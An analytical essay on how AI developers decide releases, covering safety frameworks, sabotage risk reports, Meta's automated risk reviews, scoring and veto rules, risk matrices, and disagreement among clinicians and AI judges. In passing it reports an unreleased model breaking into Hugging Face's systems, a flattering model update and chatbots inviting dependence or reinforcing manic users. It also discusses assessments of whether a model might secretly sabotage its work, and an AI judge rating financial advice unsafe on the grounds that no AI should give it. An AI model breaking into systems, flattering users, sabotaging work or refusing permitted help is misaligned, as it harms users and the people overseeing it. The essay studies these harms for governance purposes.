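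OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it considered that persuasion fell outside its definition of severe harm and mostly needed solutions across society. It didn't cite a lack of tests, and it continued to study persuasion outside the framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had much the same difficulty measuring a model's power over people's beliefs but made opposite decisions, so that difficulty can't fully explain either decision.

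In 2026 OpenAI began asking for more written argument as well as more measurement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety framework after one unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems and another had come close to the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach than the existing framework.

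A month later, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for frontier training, ideally in the form of a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of ability, and it is hard to argue about them as rigorously as engineers do about those systems.

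OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, opens by stating that the company cannot claim progress in alignment without measuring it, then explains where each of its measures falls short. This position is compatible with using safety cases, which can include measurements. But someone who believes that progress needs a measure may be slow to accept a safety case that rests mainly on one researcher's reading of a few hundred transcripts.

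A framework also gives outsiders little idea of who does the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the newspaper was right, the experts' standing inside the company changed considerably while the published rules stayed the same.

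### Two conclusions that tests could not settle

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company's safety policy at the time required it to determine whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. According to the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the policy's threshold.

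The survey again produced a number, 0 out of 16, but it summarised the opinions of a small sample. If one in ten suitable employees had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about 19% of the time (0.9^16 ≈ 0.185). The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, although they knew better than most people what an entry-level researcher there does.

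Anthropic wrote in its log that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a Sabotage Risk Report, a long argument about whether the model might secretly undermine the work it was given. The policy required such an argument only for models that had crossed the threshold. In an unscored assessment, Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low but not negligible". Two weeks later, it introduced the new Risk Reports in its log as documents that would "quantify risk", although the policy calls for reasoning and an overall assessment and doesn't require a probability.

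OpenAI used judgement to assume that GPT-6 Astra was dangerous before tests had established it. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI couldn't test this by attacking real banks and hospitals. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company relied on preliminary test results and expert assessments when it decided it couldn't rule out the Critical level. After more tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

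The framework told OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. Expert opinion was enough to trigger such expensive precautions, but OpenAI itself judged when its safeguards were good enough to end them.

Both companies turned to judgement because their tests could no longer settle the question. Neither faced the choice between a written warning and good scores that OpenAI's promise of May 2025 addressed. Senior staff had also already agreed to take the dangers in these cases seriously, whereas a researcher worried about loneliness would first have to persuade them that the review should cover it.

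### What developers disclose about other harms

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied how often anyone reports on these more ordinary harms. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 evaluations published after release, many by academics and nonprofits. They coded each for seven subjects: bias, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental impact, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. They also interviewed developers.

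Developers reported little on these subjects, and often superficially. Their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But outsiders can't find out how much electricity a training run used or what a company paid its moderators unless the company tells them.

Difficulty of measurement does not explain these gaps well. A company that trains a model has records of its electricity use and what it pays people. Bias is harder to measure well, but academics with much less access than the developer managed to test for it. The developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed said instead that they tended to give such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or a regulation required them.

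This is a problem for a simple version of the theory of commensuration, in which companies attend to whatever they can count. Electricity and wages are already expressed in numbers, but those numbers are set aside. The rival explanation fits better here, because nobody with power over the launch was asking for them. Espeland and Stevens expect a number to matter only when somebody uses it to compare things in a decision, so their version of the theory survives more easily.

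The study counts what developers publish. A developer might measure bias carefully but keep the results secret because they are embarrassing or because a competitor could learn from them. In that case, a decline in reporting would reflect more secrecy rather than less testing. The study also can't show whether unpublished results influenced a launch.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, gives companies up to 100 points for disclosing specified facts about their flagship models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies that disclose little. They found companies especially secretive about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

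In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that twelve companies' policies included provisions on accountability, but only eight, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, set conditions for halting development. This count shows how many companies have written down a condition for stopping, but a reader would have to open each policy to learn how easily the company could decide that the condition didn't apply.

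### Meta's automated risk reviews

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), by the NPR reporters Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond, describes internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Until then, people had carried out almost all of the reviews. They discussed whether a new feature might invade users' privacy, harm children or spread falsehoods, and a team could not launch the feature until the reviewers approved it.

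Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, an AI system immediately returns a decision that lists the risks it has identified and the requirements the team must meet. The team then confirms that it has met them. People still review some projects, for example when the risks are new or a team asks for advice, but no longer by default.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It said the purpose was to make decisions faster. But the documents NPR saw showed that the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

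Meta's argument is reasonable for many changes. A reviewer who spends her morning approving a new button colour has less time for a feature that shows teenagers' locations to strangers. But a person will review a new risk only if somebody first recognises it as new, and that depends on the product team's answers to the questionnaire. A team that doesn't realise its feature could help a violent ex-partner find someone may answer every question honestly and get an instant approval.

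Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them chiefly on privacy. He added that teams had sometimes treated earlier self-assessments as boxes to tick and missed significant risks.

Of the documented changes, this one comes closest to a case where people have stopped making an assessment. A discussion between reviewers could uncover a worry that no one had listed, and a fixed set of questions is less likely to uncover one. But in the same change, Meta also took away the reviewers' power to block most launches. If harmful features now get through more often, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the cause is the lost discussion or the lost veto. The change also didn't depend on a launch metric, since NPR's account concerns speed and an automated verdict rather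 than a score for each feature.

### What official rules ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed unmeasured risks in its *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST advises them to choose measures for the most significant risks and to document any risks that they will not or cannot measure. It also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

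The warning is against treating an unquantified risk as if it were zero. A company that follows the guide would leave a record that outsiders or later staff could check against what happened. But NIST can't make anyone follow it, and a company can document a risk in a file that the people approving the launch never open.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Under its chapter on safety and security, companies are to estimate how likely and how serious each major risk is, and they may use numbers, words or both. One of the code's examples of an acceptable estimate is a probability of "unlikely" and an impact of "high".

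On an ordinal scale like this, a company can't multiply "unlikely" by "high" to get an expected loss. That may protect the judgement behind the ratings, because a committee that wants to know how unlikely the harm is has to ask the person who wrote the estimate. But the ratings can also be useless if people understand "unlikely" differently.

The code is stricter about the levels that companies use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Companies generally have to define these levels by what a model can do, and the levels must be measurable. A company can therefore describe a risk in words, but it will usually need some kind of measurement to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the most serious risks, companies can't use another kind of criterion instead.

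One of those risks is harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it thought the risk unsuitable for that policy. A year later, in May 2026, it included harmful manipulation among the risk levels in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet European and Californian rules. Better tests may have made this easier, but the legal obligation is the simpler explanation.

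Rules can also lead companies to produce documents without much thought. METR (2025) published a template for a company safety policy, with example wording and blank sections, based mainly on the EU code. METR warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels, and that it might not fully comply with the rules. A company could fill in the blanks in an afternoon, so a regulator would need to see how staff used the policy before a real launch to know whether anyone had exercised judgement.

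## Whether any scoring method avoids displacement

A company that kept overlooking harms might look for a better formula, with more scores, different weights or a minimum for each kind of harm. But every formula has the same limit. Imagine two releases with identical scores, one of which also leads some bereaved users to stop seeing their friends, a harm that none of the scores covers. A rule that uses only the scores must treat the two releases alike. In symbols, if *s*(*x*) is the list of scores for release *x* and *f* is the rule that turns scores into a decision, then

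*s*(*x*) = *s*(*y*) implies *f*(*s*(*x*)) = *f*(*s*(*y*)).

This holds for any *f*, however sophisticated. The argument doesn't depend on exact ties, which are rare when a company checks hundreds of signals. If a release's scores stay the same, the decision stays the same no matter how much worse its unscored harm gets.

A company can avoid this limit only if its scores capture everything relevant or its rule accepts other input, such as a reviewer's written objection. A score may catch an unscored harm by luck, since a model that encourages dependence might also fail a test for flattery. A score can also favor a harmful model, as happened when users gave the flattering GPT-4o update good ratings. Adding scores can cover more harms, but somebody has to notice a harm before anybody can build a test for it.

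### One choice under several rules

Suppose a company must choose between two candidate releases, each with three scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. One score, "healthy reliance," measures how well the model avoids encouraging users to depend on it.

| | User preference | Safety tests | Healthy reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Release B | 50 | 90 | 80 |

If the company leaves reliance out, A wins, because the two releases are equally safe and users prefer A.

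A weighted sum counts reliance. Let *p* be the weight on preference and *r* the weight on reliance. Safety cancels out, so A leads by 20*p* on preference and B leads by 40*r* on reliance. B wins when 40*r* > 20*p*, so reliance must get more than half the weight of preference. This rule is compensatory, meaning that a higher preference score can offset A's low reliance score. With equal weights, A would overtake B once its preference score passed 90, even if its reliance score stayed at 40.

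A minimum score prevents this. If the company requires at least 60 on reliance, it blocks A, however popular A is. If it requires only 40, A gets through and wins on preference, so the team that built A will have a reason to argue for 40. A minimum of 60 also treats scores of 59 and 60 as very different, and gives B no credit for exceeding it by 20 points.

Under strict priority ordering, the company compares releases on the most important score and moves to the next score only if they tie. A and B tie on safety, so B wins if reliance comes next and A wins if preference does. But if A had scored 91 on safety, it would have won under either ordering, even though the difference could easily be noise.

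The company could treat small differences as ties, but then each release can lose to another, leaving no winner. Suppose safety scores less than three points apart count as equal, and the higher reliance score then decides. Release X scores 94 on safety and 40 on reliance, Y scores 92 and 60, and Z scores 90 and 80. Y beats X on reliance, Z beats Y on reliance, and X beats Z on safety.

ELECTRE, a family of methods that the French researcher Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, compares options in pairs to determine whether one outranks the other. Option A outranks option B only if A does at least as well on scores that carry enough of the total weight and B is not far ahead on any single score.

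Suppose preference carries 50% of the weight, safety 30% and reliance 20%, and a release outranks another if it does at least as well on measures that carry at least 70% of the weight. A does at least as well as B on preference and safety, which together carry 80%, so it meets the requirement. B does at least as well as A on safety and reliance, which carry only 50%, so it can't outrank A. Suppose there is also a veto that prevents a release from outranking another that is more than 30 points ahead of it on reliance. B is 40 points ahead, so A doesn't outrank B either. The method leaves the two unranked, and people have to decide.

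| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference and safety only | A |
| Weighted sum, reliance at less than half the weight of preference | A |
| Weighted sum, reliance at more than half the weight of preference | B |
| Minimum of 60 on reliance | B |
| Minimum of 40 on reliance, then preference | A |
| Safety first, then reliance | B |
| Safety first, then preference | A |
| Outranking, veto at a gap of more than 30 | No ranking |
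| Outranking, veto at a gap of more than 50 | A |

Each family of rules can favour A or stop it from winning, depending on a setting that somebody has to choose. Choosing 60 rather than 40 is a judgement about harm, which the company will usually have made in a conversation, perhaps months before the launch.

Martinez-Alier, Munda and O’Neill (1998), in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*, recommend methods with vetoes for environmental decisions, so that manufactured wealth cannot offset the loss of an essential natural resource. A veto can do this without giving nature strict priority over everything else. The tables they use to compare options can also include descriptions in words. But they treat such methods as a way to organise a discussion, and write that "we do not believe in algorithmic solutions of multicriteria problems".

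The equal-scores argument also applies to a veto threshold. A reliance score of 40 could mean that a model encourages slightly too much reliance in everyone, or that it is fine for most people but disastrous for the recently bereaved. Every rule in the table would give those two models the same result.

### Why risk matrices can rank harms backwards

Many organisations avoid precise scores by using a risk matrix, a grid that combines ratings of a harm's likelihood and severity. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can be much less reliable than a weighted sum, even though words such as "low" and "medium" make it look closer to human judgement. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. It can give two very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller risk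 higher.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

A risk matrix does worst when likelier harms tend to be less severe. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A harm is "low" risk if neither is high, "medium" if one is, and "high" if both are. Suppose also that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A harm with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has an expected loss of 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. A harm with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 has an expected loss of 0.065, less than half as much, but the matrix rates it medium.

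Every "low" harm on that line has a larger expected loss than every "medium" one, so a committee that wanted to reduce expected losses would do better to choose at random. Chatbot harms may follow a similar pattern, since mild flattery is common and a model that reinforces someone's psychosis is rare. The committee might have good reasons to deal with the rare, severe harm first, but if it simply followed the matrix, it would make that choice without giving any.

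Cox also points out that users have to interpret the categories, and that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings. He advises using matrices "only with careful explanations of embedded judgments", which means restoring the written reasoning that the ratings replaced.

### What happens when experts score what they read

The reliance score in the worked example has a real counterpart. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports results from more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance. Automated graders found that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 50% of the time, and the October version 97%. OpenAI did not have this test when it launched the August version, so the launch review could not have measured the weakness that OpenAI later found with it.

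The company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which made a low starting score likely. It also asked clinicians to compare replies, and they found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. The 42% comes from a different comparison, because GPT-4o is an older model, but a committee that saw only the 97% might think the problem nearly solved. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time across the sensitive subjects they reviewed, while two people who each called half the replies undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time.

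*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined such disagreement more closely. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then independently rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and the severity of possible harm. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from real differences between the replies. They disagreed somewhat more about suicide than about attention deficit disorder.

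The three psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning whether the model made its limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including almost all of the replies that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said that a model should explicitly remind users that it is an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Both had understood the instructions. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, a score neither of them believed was right. Three psychiatrists can't represent a profession, but this panel shows that an average can hide a disagreement about principle.

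Experts can agree much more when they answer narrower questions. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a set of rules for judging how a chatbot responds to someone who may be suicidal. Clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts. Across 90 simulated conversations, their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They still disagreed roughly a quarter of the time, most often because one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

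All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, and received feedback between batches, which probably brought their ratings closer together. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later description of the test, partly attributes the agreement between experts and AI judges to "the scoping down of questions." Colleagues can reliably tell whether a chatbot offered a crisis line, but they may still disagree about whether it spoke wisely to a particular frightened person, and the form no longer includes that question.

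*SAFE-Teen* (2026) reports lower agreement, 0.55, among clinicians who rated chatbots' conversations with simulated teenagers. It attributes this to real differences in clinical judgement about when a criterion applies.

VERA-MH avoids one fault of a weighted sum, which lets good behavior offset harmful behavior. It rates a chatbot on each of five dimensions of safety by the worst thing the chatbot did. If a chatbot encourages a user to rely on it instead of people, reminding the user that it is an AI doesn't improve its rating.

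### What AI judges add and miss

An AI judge, a language model that reads and scores transcripts, has the advantage of scale. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), one AI played users with conditions such as depression or mania in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. A second AI scored each exchange on 13 mental health risks, including whether the chatbot invited dependence. It produced more than 82,000 ratings, far more than a panel of psychiatrists could supply before every launch.

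The scores showed that concerning behaviour tended to increase as a conversation went on, and that risk was highest when warmth or validation reinforced the user's particular vulnerability. A test of single replies would miss this, because a reply that looks kind by itself may be the fifth in a row to tell a manic user that his plan is brilliant. Scoring can therefore reveal a harm that people had previously described only in words, if at all.

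Weilnhammer and colleagues checked the judge against ratings from 27 clinicians. The correlation between the judge and a clinician was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. By this measure the judge is as good a substitute for a clinician as another clinician would be, but that is a modest standard when clinicians agree so little. Agreement between human raters was even lower in a small trial in *EMPATH* (2026), where two psychologists agreed on 47% of 17 comparisons, about what chance would give. In a separate part of that work, two AI judges from different companies agreed closely, but *EMPATH* cautions that their agreement "does not certify validity", since both could be wrong in the same way.

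High agreement can also be misleading. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six AI judges to assess the same replies in six languages. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, and on automated decisions about people, one judge gave matching safety verdicts across languages almost 99% of the time, but its agreement after correction for chance was only 0.09. A judge that calls nearly every reply safe will almost always agree with itself, whether or not it can recognise the rare unsafe one.

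The judges were more consistent about violence than about financial advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that no AI should give it, while the others rated far less of it unsafe. All six judges were smaller or older models, and a newer one might be more consistent. But a more capable judge won't settle whether a chatbot should give financial advice, because people disagree about that too.

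A judge needs to be consistent, but it also needs to change its verdict when the right answer changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven AI judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When the researchers changed only the style of a claim, the judges correctly kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When a change in meaning altered the right answer, for example by removing a "may", the judges changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time.

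Chen and colleagues also prove that no single number can summarise both steadiness and sensitivity. A judge that always answers "safe" scores 100% for steadiness and 0% for sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit scores the reverse. Both average 50% despite failing in opposite ways, so the equal-scores problem affects the choice of a judge as well as the choice of a release. The paper's figures are for scientific claims, and judges may do better or worse on harm. But one word can change the meaning there too, as in "your daughters may not understand" and "your daughters don't understand".

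The exact score matters when a company sets a pass mark. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared AI and human ratings of five models on interpretive work. The AI ratings broadly followed the human ones but differed in size, though with only five models the pattern could be due to chance. Such a judge might help a company see whether a new version is better than the last, but it would be a poor basis for blocking a release that scores 59 and approving one that scores 60.

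AI judges can also explain their scores in fluent prose, which may make the judges more persuasive than they should be. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that the judges' output often looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong.

A company can limit what it loses through scoring by keeping the transcripts, the experts' comments and the spread of their ratings with each score. Jafari and colleagues suggest closer human review when there is strong disagreement. In the worked example, a committee would then see that A's score of 40 came from three experts' ratings of 10, 20 and 90, and would ask the first two experts what had alarmed them.

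### How people compare things without a common unit

Martinez-Alier and colleagues argue that people can compare options and choose for good reasons without a common unit, which they call weak comparability. This would be their reply to a manager who argues that a committee choosing B over A has traded off preference against reliance anyway, so it may as well write the weights down.

Part of their argument is that "better" is incomplete without a noun. Someone can be a better economist than a colleague without being a better person. Similarly, A may be the better entertainer and B the better companion for a lonely user, so the question of which is the better release is incomplete. The committee has to decide what the model is for, and it can argue about that without assigning any weights.

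They also use a 1919 example from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Two factories make the same amount of the same product. One uses 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, the other 300 workers and 40 tons. Neurath thought the choice between such plans depended on questions like whether solar or water power would improve, and whether people would freeze in the future if one generation burned too much coal. Planners could discuss those questions sensibly without converting labour and coal into a single unit.

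The economist Ludwig von Mises replied that rational economic calculation is impossible without prices. His argument has force for whole economies, where people make millions of such choices and can't discuss each one, but less for a company that releases a few major models a year.

The philosopher Ruth Chang (not the Chang of the experiments on numbers) goes further. She argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal, a relation she calls being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, may be on a par in creativity. Mozart was clearly more creative than some hopeless painter, and a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, could lead from that painter to Michelangelo. It would be odd if one small improvement made a painter impossible to compare with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, though nobody can say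 that either was more creative. Other philosophers think it is merely vague which of them was more creative.

If Chang is right, a manager who finds neither option better is not necessarily confused or short of data, and a more precise score won't help her. She has to commit to one option and explain why. Parents who object to a chatbot that imitates their dead child might accept such a decision more readily than a calculation. They might also reject any weighing, in words or in numbers. Martinez-Alier and colleagues mention the Uwa of Colombia, who declared their land sacred to keep oil companies out. A formal method can represent such a claim as a veto, but somebody must still decide which claims deserve one.

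### Four ways to give words a formal role

The most direct remedy is to let a reviewer stop a launch without supplying a score. The equal-scores argument then no longer applies, because two releases with the same scores can receive different decisions. But this remedy works by giving ethics staff authority, so a successful veto would be little evidence that metrics had been displacing unscored assessments.

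The outcome of a veto also depends heavily on who holds it. If a score below 3 on boundaries had meant a veto, the strictest psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study would have blocked at least 92% of the replies, and the most lenient would have blocked almost none. A company that appoints its own reviewers can choose lenient ones, or stop renewing the contracts of strict ones.

Giving more people a veto also blocks more harmless releases. Suppose each of five reviewers would wrongly object to 10% of harmless releases, independently of the others. At least one would object to 41% of them (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Requiring two objections would reduce this to about 8%, but a reviewer who was the only one to understand a harm could then no longer stop the release.

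Requiring a written reply is a milder option. Before approving a launch, the person responsible would have to answer each recorded concern by accepting it, rejecting it with a reason or asking for more evidence. US agencies have long had to respond to significant public comments when they make rules. In a company, this requirement would make it hard for a concern to go unread, and would leave a record when someone decided that user ratings outweighed it. Staff who expected an answer might also raise worries they would otherwise keep to themselves.

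Answering each concern in writing takes time, and a manager with 80 concerns to answer by Friday will copy and paste. She may also write down reasons that had nothing to do with her decision. In an interview Ossandón and colleagues published in 2021, Espeland says this happens in academic hiring, where people sometimes like a candidate first and build the argument afterwards. It would be harder for the manager to do the same if she were asked to record, before the A/B results arrive, what evidence would make her delay the launch.

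A safety case requires a whole argument instead of separate replies. For release A, the main claim might be that it won't make lonely users more dependent than the current model does. Supporting claims would cover long conversations, bereaved users and teenagers, each backed by evidence such as a score, a transcript or a clinician's opinion. A critic can then challenge a particular step. She might accept the score of 40 but show that the test included no conversation longer than ten messages. Two releases with the same scores may need quite different arguments, and one of those arguments may fail.

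But the people who write a safety case usually want the product approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, concluded that a careful safety case could have prevented the disaster, but the people who prepared the Nimrod's had assumed the aircraft was safe. A company can reduce this risk by paying somebody else to write the strongest case against the launch.

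The remaining option is to put everything into words, including the user ratings. The experiments on quantification fixation suggest that this would remove the advantage of facts that have numbers, but it would also lose information. If the company describes scores from 40 to 59 as "weak", a committee can't distinguish a release at 41 from one at 58. It might be better to keep the figures but give every concern, scored or not, equal space and a concrete example.

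### The case for numbers as a check on judgement

Jafari and colleagues discovered how much their psychiatrists disagreed only because they asked for scores. Three written opinions might each have seemed sound, and a company could have picked the one it preferred. Scores make it easier to see when a verdict depends on the reviewer, or when a reviewer is harsher on models that write in an unfamiliar dialect. An ethics team that wants its judgement taken seriously therefore has a reason to let it be checked this way.

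Confident experts can also be poor predictors. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier research in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas usually did as well or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, with experts clearly better in only a small minority.

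A formula always gives the same answer for the same observations, and personal dislikes don't affect how it combines them. An AI company that kept track records for its testers could have the testers supply the observations and use a formula to combine them.

Meehl himself described a case in which a formula fails. The formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to have been included in the formula, yet anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction. The GPT-4o testers who found the model "slightly off" may have noticed a problem that the metrics similarly left out. Meehl also warned that people too often think they have found such an exception and override a good formula for bad reasons.

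The research on formulas also covers predictions that somebody could later check, such as whether a patient recovered or a student graduated. A company rarely learns whether its chatbot made a particular user lonelier over six months, so it can't fit a reliable formula or tell its good testers from its bad ones. A formula also can't settle the disagreement between the strict and lenient psychiatrists, because they wanted different things from a chatbot and were not making rival predictions.

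### Espeland and Sauder on living with rankings

In the 2021 interview, José Ossandón asked Espeland and Sauder what they would tell managers, and neither proposed abolishing numbers. They saw no sign that law school rankings would collapse soon. Sauder said that as a dean he would try to teach people how to read the rankings, since a change of one rank means nothing while a change of ten may mean something. He added that if the people around the dean wouldn't listen, "you probably should not take that job". A launch committee could apply Sauder's advice about small changes by refusing to discuss differences smaller than a test's margin of error.

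He also suggested asking what a number was designed for and whether people now use it for something else. Thumbs-up clicks can show which replies users enjoy. A company that uses them to decide whether a model is safe for a grieving person has changed their purpose, perhaps without anyone deciding to.

Espeland wants managers to ask what important things they are not measuring. Her example was organisational culture, which managers often call vital, but she then remarked that a survey might measure it. Even a leading critic of quantification suggested a measure for something she had named as unmeasured, and a committee that asked her question would probably do the same. Sometimes it should, if a test could track the harm. At other times it would do better to have someone read the conversations and report back.

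They also discussed limiting how far from the work a person can be and still judge it. An AI company could require an executive who approves a model to spend an afternoon talking to it, or to leave the decision to colleagues who had. Talking to the model would bring her closer to what the testers knew and make her less dependent on their percentages. Espeland doubted that senior people would initiate such a change, because they would have to admit they were too far away to judge and give up some of their discretion.
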